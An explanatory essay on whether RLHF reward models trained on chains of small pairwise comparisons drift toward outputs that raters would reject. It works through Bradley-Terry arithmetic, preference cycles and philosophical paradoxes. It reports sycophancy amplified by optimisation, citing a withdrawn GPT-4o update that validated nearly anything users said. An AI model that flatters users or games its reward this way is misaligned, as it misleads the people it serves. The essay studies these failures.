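# Whether Chains of Small Pairwise Preferences Push Reward Models Toward Outputs Raters Would Reject

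## How small comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it where no formula or automatic test can settle what a good answer is, such as when comparing two poems or the clarity of two explanations. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as machine learning.

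A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks one. Training turns many such choices into a single reward, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. The open question is whether individually sound choices can add up to a reward for extreme answers that the same raters would reject if they saw them beside the model's answers from the start of training.

### What raters compare

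*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three phases usually used to train a language model on human preferences. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained language model on examples of good answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people to choose between them, and fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it gives any answer a single score. In the last phase they train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Researchers call the language model in this phase the policy, meaning a distribution that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

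Lambert gives a typical pair of answers in *Lecture 2* of an online course. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the color to light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The rater picks the first and does not have to decide whether it deserves a seven or a nine. Much of the appeal of comparisons is that people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign calibrated scores, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

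Some rating forms ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater must favor one answer. Developers usually reduce the result to a binary choice, which makes slight and strong preferences identical in the training data. The Llama 2 team added a term that widened the score gap for strongly preferred answers, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains.

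Raters judge an answer relative to the others on the screen. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct in any global sense, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong. He also reports that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative of it, so developers who train in several rounds keep collecting fresh pairs (the Llama 2 team did so in 14 stages). Answers from closely related models can be very alike. Raters therefore probably spend most of their time comparing similar answers, and seldom see an answer from late in training next to one from the start.

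A chain is a sequence of answers in which raters compare each answer only with its near neighbours. An endpoint comparison is a direct comparison of the first and last answers in a chain, which raters may never make in ordinary data collection.

### From choices to scores

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

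$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The log-odds of A beating B equal A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. A wins about 73% of the time if its score is 1 higher, and about 98% if it is 4 higher.

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a numerical score. For each recorded choice, training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$. If the chosen answer's score is 1 higher than the other's, the loss is about 0.31; if it is 1 lower, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction is larger. Pukdee and colleagues show that, over a whole dataset, training brings the predicted win rates as close as it can to the raters' actual win rates, weighting each pair by how often raters compared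 it. A pair that nobody compared has no weight, so the reward model's prediction for it comes entirely from scores fitted to other pairs.

The rule assumes that preferences can be ranked in a consistent order, because it represents them as numerical scores. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, even if raters would prefer C to A. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

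Because the formula uses only the differences between scores, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Rafailov and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version, in which adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The scores therefore have no natural zero and no mark for "good enough". By contrast, an engineer who designs a heating controller can write down a target temperature. Lambert draws a similar contrast in the textbook's chapter on the nature of preferences, noting that most reward or cost functions can return an explicit optimal behaviour while models of human preferences cannot.

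The data can still include a limit on warmth, but only through a comparison. If raters choose a moderately warm answer over a very warm one, fitting the model to that choice tends to lower the scores of very warm answers. If the warmer answer wins every pair, the data contain no evidence that any amount of warmth is enough, and the scores for still warmer answers depend on how the network extrapolates.

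### From scores to a trained policy

In the last phase the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers do not chase the score alone. The standard objective is expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy, which is normally the fine-tuned model from the first phase:

$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big] \; - \; (\text{penalty weight}) \times \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

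Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers the policy gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer is under the policy than under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training favours high reward over staying close to the reference policy, and it increases as the penalty weight gets smaller.

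Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. They also restate a known result about where the optimum lies. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\text{penalty weight}}\right),$$

so each extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds by the same factor, and the factor grows with the optimisation pressure. The penalty depends on distance from the reference policy and on nothing else. It restrains a move towards answers that raters would love exactly as much as an equally long move towards answers they would refuse.

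Other methods use fewer steps. Best-of-N selection generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Its implicit score for an answer is the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which works from pairwise win probabilities instead of Bradley-Terry scores and trains the policy towards a fixed margin between the chosen and the rejected answer. They wanted to avoid an assumption that bears directly on chains of preferences. Both RLHF and DPO assume that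 a score for each answer can stand in for preferences between pairs.

### The ladder

An invented example makes the problem concrete. Suppose a user sends a short story and asks for comments, and suppose there are eleven versions of the reply, identical except for how much they praise the story. Level 0 contains no praise. Level 10 calls the story a masterpiece. Raters compare the versions two at a time, with these results:

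- when the two replies are one to three levels apart, the higher level wins 60% of the time;
- when they are more than three levels apart, the higher level wins 20% of the time.

These numbers are hypothetical, and real raters' preferences would be unlikely to reverse so abruptly between a gap of three levels and a gap of four. On this ladder, raters prefer the higher level in every small step, and four such steps (0 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 9, 9 to 10) reach the top. But when raters compare the endpoints directly, they choose level 0 over level 10 four times out of five.

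The pattern is an intransitive preference, which means that A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. The ladder's preferences even form a cycle, in which level 6 beats level 3, level 3 beats level 0, and level 0 beats level 6. No set of eleven scores can reproduce this cycle, because the first two preferences require level 6 to score higher than level 0, and the third requires it to score lower. The eleven levels make 55 possible pairs, of which 27 are small steps and 28 are large jumps, so the fitted scores depend heavily on which pairs raters see. A reward model fitted only to comparisons between neighbouring levels would score level 10 highest. The example assumes that raters have these preferences, and it would take evidence to show whether real raters do.

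### Reversal, overshoot and tilt

The ladder shows one kind of drift, reversal, in which raters prefer every small step but reject the endpoint. The same thing can happen to a car buyer who accepts a dozen upgrades, such as better seats and a bigger engine, each for a little more money. The car ends up costing twice as much as the basic model, which the buyer would have chosen if the dealer had shown the two side by side at the outset. At each step the improvement was obvious and the extra cost was easy to dismiss, but the cost dominates when the final car is compared with the basic one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, explain cycles in much the same way, saying that different attributes dominate different comparisons.

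Overshoot can happen even when raters' preferences are consistent. The reward keeps rising past the level raters like best because no one asked them about higher levels. Suppose a cook serves soup with a little salt, then somewhat more, and diners prefer the saltier bowl each time. The cook may conclude that salt improves soup and keep adding it, although the diners have a favourite level and would have said so if they had tasted saltier bowls. Unlike the ladder, these preferences fit a single list of scores that rises to a peak and then falls, and a few comparisons beyond the peak would reveal it. On the ladder, more comparisons would improve the fit on average, but no scores could match all the answers.

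Tilt is a small, consistent lean towards a trait, in the raters' choices or in the reward, that optimisation enlarges. Suppose shoppers pick the redder of two tomatoes 52 times in 100. A grower who saves seed only from the reddest plants will, after enough seasons, have a field of very red tomatoes, though hardly any shopper cared much about colour. Lambert lists several leans familiar to people who collect preference data, including sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of truth) and a taste for long answers and certain formatting. Tilt can occur alone or alongside a reversal or an overshoot. Alone, it implies that the change is out of proportion to the strength of the preference behind it, but not that anyone would reject the result.

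### "Extreme" and "reject"

People call a trained model's output extreme for different reasons. One is that an answer has a very high level of some trait, like the reply at level 10. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* of the same course that the training run had looked good on the company's metrics. The episode alone does not show whether reversal, overshoot or tilt caused the high level of the trait.

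A policy can also be extreme because its outputs have lost their variety. Raheja and Pochhi describe the limiting case, in which there is no penalty and the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer. That answer may be mild. A policy can also produce text that no longer makes sense, which usually indicates a fault in the training procedure. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of their own method, without its weighting of examples, could cause the language model to degenerate. Neither problem requires a chain of small preferences. Here, "extreme" without qualification means a high level of a trait.

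Raters "reject" an answer if they choose the other one more than half the time when they see the two together. By this definition, they reject level 10 of the ladder when it is compared with level 0, because it wins only 20% of those comparisons.

Whether raters would reject an output depends on which answer it is compared with. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. Suppose that in such an experiment the gold score rises, then falls halfway back to its starting value. The final answers would lose to those from the peak but still beat those from the start. This would be evidence of overshoot, but not of rejection in an endpoint comparison, which sets the final answers against the starting ones.

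Failing an expert's check and causing regret later are both different from being rejected by raters in the sense that matters for a chain of comparisons. Raters can prefer a fluent answer that a doctor would mark as wrong. They can do this even when both answers are wrong, because they are only comparing the two on screen. A patient may also choose the more reassuring of two replies about a mole, choose it again when shown both a second time, and regret it a month later.

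## Three views on whether the drift is real

Researchers have often written about cyclic preferences, noisy judgements and sycophantic models, but seldom about chains of comparisons. Their work supplies premises for three views. The built-in view holds that drift follows from using a single score. The resistance view holds that the method mostly corrects itself. The amplification view attributes drift to biased raters and strong optimisation, which would produce extreme outputs even if everyone's preferences were perfectly consistent. Most of the researchers cited below never took a position on chains, so these views go beyond what they claimed.

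### The built-in view

The case begins with arithmetic. Around any loop of answers, differences between scores cancel:

$$[r(A) - r(B)] + [r(B) - r(C)] + [r(C) - r(A)] = 0.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model each bracket is the log-odds of one comparison, so for any scores to fit, the raters' log-odds around the loop must sum to zero too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with a cycle of three answers, in which each answer beats the next in two-thirds of comparisons. The log-odds sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, so no scores fit. In the ladder's cycle of levels 0, 3 and 6, the log-odds are 0.41 for level 3 over level 0, 0.41 for level 6 over level 3, and 1.39 for level 0 over level 6, and they sum to 2.20. Any scores the model learns must therefore give a wrong prediction for at least one of these three comparisons.

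Which one is wrong depends on the pairs that raters see. Suppose they compare only level 0 with level 3 and level 3 with level 6. Scores of 0, 0.41 and 0.81 then match the data perfectly, but they also imply that raters would choose level 6 over level 0 about 69% of the time, when they would actually do so 20% of the time. Training would not reveal the error. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training recovers the preferences in a dataset when a Bradley-Terry model can represent them, but the guarantee covers only pairs that occur in the data. Their definition of "can represent" also considers only those pairs, so these data meet it.

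If raters instead compare all three pairs equally often, the order reverses and level 0 gets the highest score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the sample. Level 0 wins 40% of its comparisons with level 3 and 80% with level 6, an average of 60%, while level 3 averages 50% and level 6 averages 40%. The fitted model predicts that level 0 beats level 3 about 57% of the time, so it now gets the small steps wrong. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes standard RLHF as behaving like a Borda count, which ranks candidates by their average result against all the others, so the order of two answers can depend on which other answers are present. Here, levels 0 and 3 swap places once raters compare both with level 6.

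The same problem could easily arise in real training. Raters mostly see similar answers, so the comparison between the first and last answers in a chain is the one most likely to be missing. The data then contain the raters' preference for each answer over the one before it, but omit their preference for the first answer over the last.

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each rater's are transitive, as Munos and colleagues note. For example, three raters might compare responses with praise levels 0, 3 and 6. One always likes more praise and ranks them 6, 3, 0. Another likes moderate praise but hates gushing, and ranks them 3, 0, 6. The third wants either no praise or wholehearted praise, and ranks them 0, 6, 3. Majorities then prefer 3 to 0, 6 to 3, and 0 to 6. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model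 fails to represent a set of preferences if and only if such a cycle exists. Under its model of how people rank responses, three raters are enough to make at least one cycle nearly certain as the number of responses grows.

These authors do not go as far as the built-in view. Munos and colleagues, like Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, cite the limits of scores as a reason to use models that compare two answers directly. Munos and colleagues also assume that both answers in a pair come independently from the same policy, so any two answers it can produce have some chance of being compared, whereas the endpoints of a strict chain never are.

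The argument also has a gap, because the impossibility of fitting scores to a cycle does not explain why a policy would drift in one direction rather than another. In the example from Dong and colleagues, the cycle is symmetrical, so the best-fitting scores are all equal and the reward model does not rank any output above the others. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe Bradley-Terry models as no better than random guessing on cyclic preferences, and random guessing would not push a policy in any particular direction. To explain drift, the built-in view needs both a cycle and data that leave out one side of it.

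### The resistance view

Chess ratings can predict the results of games between players who have never met because a chain of games links them. Defenders of the built-in view object to the same inference in reward models. If raters' preferences fit a single score, comparisons between neighbouring outputs are enough, because the fitted differences add up to the correct prediction for the endpoints. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the cycles in raters' preferences are real, and a defender of the resistance view would say that many of them are noise.

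Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formalize this idea in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* by treating each judge's verdicts as a noisy copy of a true order that has no cycles. Each judge independently reverses each true preference with a fixed probability. Their procedure pools the judges' verdicts, then breaks every cycle by deleting verdicts with the smallest possible total weight. They prove that if each verdict is right more than half the time, the probability that this procedure preserves the true order approaches one as judges are added. However, their judges are language models, and the theorem assumes that a true order exists. If raters consistently prefer level 0 to level 6, adding raters will only make the cycle clearer.

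Even then, the deletion rule would help on the ladder. With 100 raters per pair, level 3 leads level 0 by 20 votes, level 6 leads level 3 by 20, and level 0 leads level 6 by 60. The rule would break the cycle by dropping one of the two small steps, which have the smallest margins, and keeping the endpoint comparison. This only works if raters compared the endpoints directly.

The claim that cycles are nearly certain also looks weaker. The model in *Statistical Impossibility* gives each response a fixed utility, and labellers pick responses with probability proportional to utility. Over many labellers, such choices fit Bradley-Terry scores exactly. The cycles come from random variation in a finite panel, which averages out when one score is fitted to a lot of data. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels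 each comparison. This conflicts with the Borda account, at least in that setting, although no ranking can respect every majority in a cycle.

Besides, a cycle somewhere among thousands of responses need not involve different levels of a trait such as praise. The three-rater cycle above depended on someone who liked the middle reply least. If each rater instead has one favourite level and likes a reply less the further it is from that level in either direction, majorities among an odd number of raters cannot form a cycle, a long-established result in voting theory. Most people's tastes in praise or length are probably like this. The result does not rule out cycles within a single rater's judgements, like those of the car buyer who accepts every upgrade.

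Adding praise might also limit the drift by making replies worse in other ways. The ladder varies only the praise, which a real language model probably could not do. A reply that calls a story a masterpiece has less room for useful comments, and it contradicts any criticism it still contains. Raters could notice this when comparing level 8 with level 9, without ever seeing level 0. Higher levels would then start losing to the levels just below them before the top of the ladder, and those comparisons would be enough to lower their scores. This conjecture about what raters notice seems plausible for praise and length, but less so for a trait like a confident tone, which can increase without making the text visibly worse.

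Better data may also help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suspect that reward models are brittle mainly because preference datasets are narrow, machine-labelled or poorly checked. They kept the plain Bradley-Terry objective and focused on curating 26 million preference pairs. Human annotators labelled a core set under strict rules, such as having to use a search engine for factual claims, and language models guided by those labels helped to extend it. They say the resulting reward models resist stylistic bias. They also found no consistent gain from changing the training objective, though they limit that finding to one series of models. Resisting stylistic bias is different from handling a cycle of preferences, but poor data may well explain some apparent failures of the score.

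Dong and colleagues give another reason the drift may be limited. A reward model scores its internal representation of an answer, so answers with the same representation get the same score. If levels 7 to 10 of praise share a representation, training doesn't push the policy from 7 to 10. A richer representation loses less information about what raters prefer, but it tends to expose more preference cycles that no score can fit. A reward model that represents praise coarsely therefore has some protection against drift, but it also ignores differences that raters care about.

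### The amplification view

One view is that the chain of pairwise preferences is incidental to the drift. Even if raters' preferences contain no cycles and the reward model learns them correctly, a slight but consistent preference can lead to extreme outputs under enough optimisation pressure.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make a similar argument about sycophancy in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, using the term only for agreement with a user's false belief. They write that optimisation pressure "can amplify but does not create" such biases, which they trace to raters' comparisons. One of their theorems links a bias in those comparisons to a bias in the reward when a score fits the preferences exactly. Such preferences contain no cycles, so sycophancy can grow even without them.

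They also suggest why raters might favour agreeable answers. An agreeable answer can feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's mistake. Neither explanation depends on the compared answers being similar. A rater who believes the same falsehood as the user will tend to pick the answer that affirms it, whether the correction beside it came from the same model or a very different one.

Optimisation can produce a policy that raters would reject even when their preferences are consistent and unbiased. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three answers, X, Y and Z, whose scores are 0, log 9 and log 2. The win rates fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the policy must give X twice as often as Y, a crude stand-in for a penalty that ties it to a reference policy. The highest average reward, 0.73, comes from giving X two-thirds of the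 time, Y one-third and Z never. Always giving Z averages only 0.69, yet it narrowly beats the other policy, winning 50 of every 99 comparisons. Y's very high score raises the average enough to offset the zeros from X, but a head-to-head comparison counts each win once, however large the difference in scores.

Rejection on the ladder is harder to explain on the amplification view. If raters lean towards praise at every distance, they will choose the extreme output at level 10 over level 0, even if a writing teacher would object. Raters would probably reject an output by a wide margin only if optimisation pushed past the levels that anyone rated, which is overshoot.

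### What each view predicts for the ladder

Suppose researchers write the ladder's eleven replies, collect real raters' comparisons between near neighbours and fit a reward model. They then ask raters to compare level 0 with level 10 and add those comparisons to the training data.

| View | Small steps | Level 0 against level 10 | Effect of adding endpoint comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | The higher level wins all the way up | Raters choose level 0, against the reward model's prediction | Level 10's score falls, and the fit to the small steps gets worse |
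| Resistance | The higher level wins at first and loses near the top; apparent cycles fade with more raters | Raters mostly agree with the reward model | Little change |
| Amplification | The higher level wins all the way up | Raters choose level 10, as the reward model predicts | Little change; strong optimisation still favours level 10 |

If each of the ten steps wins 60% of the time and preferences fit a single score, level 10 should beat level 0 about 98% of the time. On the ladder as described, it wins only 20% of the time. Judgments from a few dozen raters could distinguish these predictions.

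However, a win for level 0 would not establish the built-in view, because overshoot could produce the same result. Asking raters to compare levels near the top would distinguish the two. Raters whose favourite is level 4 would choose level 9 over level 10, while raters who prefer each step up the ladder would choose level 10. The answer might also differ between traits, so a result for praise might not hold for length.

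### The cruxes

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

- Do raters prefer each small step and still reject the endpoint? If they seldom do, the built-in view rests on a sound theorem with little to apply it to. The cycles that matter are those that persist as more raters join and that run along a trait training can increase.
- What does a reward model infer about pairs that nobody compared? The arithmetic above treats every score as a free number. A real reward model is a neural network that reads the text, and it may have learned from other prompts that people dislike gushing. It may also simply extend the upward trend.
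- How much does one round of optimisation add? A reward model that ranks level 10 first does little harm if the policy stays near level 2. The amplification view needs a small lean to become a large change at the pressures developers actually use.
- Do repeated rounds compound the drift? If developers collect fresh comparisons from each new policy, raters who began with levels 0 to 3 may later see levels 3 to 6, and then 6 to 9. Munos and colleagues point out that a reward model from one round goes out of date as the answers shift, so developers have to train it afresh. If they use only the new comparisons, nothing in the data refers to level 0 any more. A defender of the resistance view would call the same process a correction, since raters get to see the newest excesses and can vote them down.

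## Whether raters prefer each step and reject the sum

Long before language models existed, psychologists were looking for people who prefer each small step in a chain but reject the end result, and philosophers were asking whether anyone could be right to do so. Their cases involve gambles and imagined pains. For chatbot answers, most of the evidence comes from language models judging in place of people.

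### Tversky's gambles

The classic experiment, in Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), used a series of five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble cut the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Expected winnings rose from $1.46 for the first gamble to $1.83 for the last. Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a circle, which made the chances of neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart.

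Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight whose early choices leaned towards the pattern he was looking for, and had each of them choose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Most tended to take the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance of winning when the gambles came from opposite ends of the line. He explained this with a simple rule he called a lexicographic semiorder, under which people go by the prize if the chances are close and by the chance if they are far apart. Under this rule, the small loss in each step doesn't affect the choice, and the accumulated loss matters only when someone compares the ends.

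A rater might treat extra praise like a gamble's bigger prize and a slight loss of candour like its lower chance of winning. But Tversky chose both the gambles and the students to bring out the pattern, so his experiment is better evidence that people can choose this way than that they often do.

Researchers dispute whether individual people hold intransitive preferences at all. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Researchers had usually tested whether someone who picks A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, also picks A over C more than half the time. Regenwetter and his co-authors pointed out that a person can fail this test without ever holding an intransitive preference, because someone who ranks the options consistently on each occasion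 but changes ranking between occasions can produce a cycle in the totals. They found that many of the datasets fit this account.

Their account does have testable limits. Any single ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A". If every choice comes from some consistent ranking, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) + P(B \text{ beats } C) + P(C \text{ beats } A) \le 2.$$

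In the ladder, level 3 beats level 0 in 60% of comparisons, 6 beats 3 in 60%, and 0 beats 6 in 80%. These win rates add up to 2, which is exactly the limit. Only one mixture of consistent rankings could produce them: 20% of raters rank the levels 6, 3, 0 from best to worst, 40% rank them 3, 0, 6, and 40% rank them 0, 6, 3. The last ranking puts moderate praise at the bottom, which seems an odd preference for 40% of raters to have. If every rater has a single favourite level and likes replies less the further they are from it, no mixture of rankings gives these win rates, and some raters would have to be choosing by something like Tversky's rule.

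This inequality is a weak test for longer chains. With ten one-level steps and the return from level 10 to level 0, a consistent ranking can satisfy at most ten of the eleven preferences, so the limit is 10. Ten steps at 60% contribute only 6, and a unanimous rejection of level 10 brings the total to 7. A long run of weak preferences followed by a flat rejection could therefore pass. Psychologists care a great deal whether the cause is intransitive preferences or consistent preferences that change, but developers have less reason to, because a reward model learns from win rates, which can be the same in both cases.

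### The self-torturer and the spectrum

In Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle of the self-torturer, a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one and collect $10,000, but he can never turn it back. Each increase seems worth taking for the money, but at the top settings he is in so much pain that he would gladly give up the whole fortune to return to 0.

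The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels developed cases in which the steps are small but noticeable. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, gives one of Rachels's examples:

- A is one year of excruciating agony.
- B is two years of slightly milder pain.
- C is four years of pain slightly milder than that.
- The duration keeps doubling until Z, which is about 33.6 million years of something like a hangnail.

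To many people, option A, a year of torture, seems better than B, B seems better than C, and so on to Z, yet Z seems better than A. Anyone who starts at Z and accepts each small improvement ends up with the year of torture.

*Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* restates Temkin's argument with 12 experiences, from excruciating torture through food poisoning and migraine to a mosquito bite. It rests on four claims:

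1. A painful experience is better than one that is only a little milder but lasts sufficiently longer.
2. A finite series of such small steps leads from torture to a mosquito bite.
3. Many years of a mosquito bite are better than a month of torture.
4. Betterness is transitive, so an experience that is better than a second one is also better than anything the second one improves on.

Under claims 1 and 2, each experience in the series is better than the next. It then follows from claim 4 that torture is better than the mosquito bite, which contradicts claim 3. Temkin thinks philosophers should seriously consider giving up claim 4. According to the paper, though, claim 1 is the weakest of the four, because it has to hold for every neighbouring pair in the series, whereas claim 3 compares just two starkly different things. If each of the 11 step judgements had an independent 95% chance of being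 right, all 11 would be right only 57% of the time.

The paper also discusses what a person with cyclic judgements should do. If they always take the better of the options in front of them, they will pay a little for each improvement and end up back where they started with less money. Trying to pick the best of the whole set also fails, because every option is worse than some other, so the rule gives no guidance and would even permit choosing the torture. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt that betterness can run in cycles, and suggests instead that some neighbours in the series may have no ranking.

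### Nebel's reply

Nebel argues, without assuming transitivity, that the step judgements and the endpoint judgement cannot all be correct. He needs only the weaker badness principle, which is that anything worse than a bad thing is also bad. The matching goodness principle is that anything better than a good thing is also good.

He first adds three years of ecstasy to every item in the series, which he supposes is just enough to make A neutral overall. Item D, with eight years of terrible pain, is still bad. E seems worse than D, so E is bad, and by the same reasoning, so is every later item, including Z. But A seems worse than Z, so by the badness principle A must be bad too, although he supposed it was neutral.

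The version he finds most compelling varies pleasure and pain together. A is now about 100 million years of mild pleasure with one year of agony. Each step halves the time in pleasure and doubles the time in pain, while making the pleasure slightly more intense and the pain slightly milder. Z is three years of ecstasy with 33.6 million years of very mild pain. Each item seems much worse than the one before it, yet people who shared the original judgements will find Z better than A, and will call A bad and Z good. But by the badness principle, B is bad because it is worse than A, C is bad because it is worse than B, and so on to Z.

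Someone who wants to keep the judgments about both the steps and the endpoint can do so in two ways. One is to reject the principles. Temkin describes a case that seems to support this. At each step a head gains many hairs, but their distribution becomes slightly less even. Each head seems hairier than the last, but the final one has a six-inch bald spot and counts as bald. Nebel replies that if the number of hairs affects which head is hairier, it should also affect whether a head is hairy at all. He adds that rejecting the goodness principle would allow a person to want one outcome, prefer a second to it, and not want the second. He doubts that anyone could have that combination of attitudes.

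The other way out is to deny that anything is simply good or bad. Perhaps "good" is like "tall", which depends on the comparison being made. Nebel replies that the contradiction returns once the standard of comparison is fixed, for example by asking whether each life is better than no life at all. A subtler proposal is that whether one life is better than another depends on a reference point, which shifts along the series. Nebel objects that the steps seem just as convincing from a neutral viewpoint, such as that of someone choosing which of these lives to create.

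That leaves rejecting a step or rejecting the endpoint. Nebel is not certain which is wrong, but he tentatively treats the series as related to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. A slight change in intensity never seems decisive when duration changes a lot, but enough slight changes add up to a decisive one. He thinks it would not help to say that neighbouring items are "on a par", with neither better nor worse. If A were bad and B were not, B would surely be better than A. So if the two are on a par and A is bad, B is bad too, and badness still spreads from one item to the next.

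The argument also applies to raters. Suppose they find level 0 of the ladder acceptable and level 10 unacceptable, but prefer every level to the one below. Then somewhere on the ladder they prefer an unacceptable reply to the acceptable one just below it. Nebel would say that judgement cannot be right, though he accepts that people often have intransitive preferences.

### Which judgement should guide training

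If raters misjudge the individual steps, a reward model trained on those judgments will learn the same mistake, and developers should give more weight to raters' comparisons of the endpoints. But if raters misjudge the endpoints instead, the drift may be an improvement that they fail to recognise when they see it all at once.

There is some evidence against trusting close comparisons, though it comes from model judges. For *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) wrote answers that followed a set of formatting instructions perfectly, then rewrote them to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering without breaking any instruction. They told four judges to consider only the instructions and allowed ties. In direct comparisons, the judges declared a tie in 2.4% to 7.3% of cases. When the same judges scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, the two versions' scores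 matched in 85% to 93% of cases. Part of this gap probably reflects the scale, since two perfect answers can easily both get a 7.

In a second test, the researchers applied one of these rewrites to the losing answer and asked the judges again. The judges' preference flipped about 35% of the time when they compared the answers directly and about 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately. If human raters behave similarly, putting two nearly equal answers side by side draws their attention to whatever differs, even if it has nothing to do with quality. Raters comparing one step with the next would then tend to reward small differences in praise.

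Endpoint comparisons also have problems. Suppose each new version of an explanation corrects one error and adds a sentence. Readers might approve every correction, yet choose the short, wrong original over the long, accurate final version because the final version looks like hard work. The errors were easy to check one at a time but are harder to find all at once. *ELSPR* (2025), which studies inconsistent judgements in judge models' training data, identifies a similar difficulty when answers differ greatly in style. If one answer is the most rigorous and another the most vivid, no single criterion determines which is better, and a judge may choose inconsistently. The reference point can also shift, because a gushing reply probably looks worse beside a cool one than it would to a user who sees it alone.

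No philosophical argument settles, for every trait, whether to trust raters' judgements of the steps or of the endpoints. For praise, the endpoint comparison seems the better guide, since raters can take in both replies quickly and don't have to imagine millions of years of discomfort. The step comparisons can still be used alongside it. Every level on the ladder loses to some other level, so no reply beats all the rest. But levels 0 to 3 each beat seven of the ten others, while level 10 beats only three. When all the comparisons are counted, the most extreme reply looks like one of the worst choices, even though it beats its nearest neighbours.

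It would be harder to repair the data by finding the mistaken step and relabelling it. On some accounts of vagueness, the judgement goes wrong at a particular step but nobody can know which, while on others no particular step is mistaken. Either way, a developer checking the comparisons one at a time could approve them all.

### Consistent people, cyclic majorities

The three imaginary raters who disagreed about praise had consistent rankings, yet their majorities formed a cycle. Munos and colleagues show the same pattern in numbers, with three people who each score three answers:

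| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Ranking, best first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Person 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1, 2, 3 |

Answer 1 beats answer 2 by two to one, because persons 1 and 3 prefer it. Answer 2 beats answer 3 by the same margin, because persons 2 and 3 prefer it, and answer 3 beats answer 1 by the same margin, because persons 1 and 2 prefer it. If answers 1, 2 and 3 are the replies with praise levels 6, 3 and 0, these are the imaginary raters' rankings.

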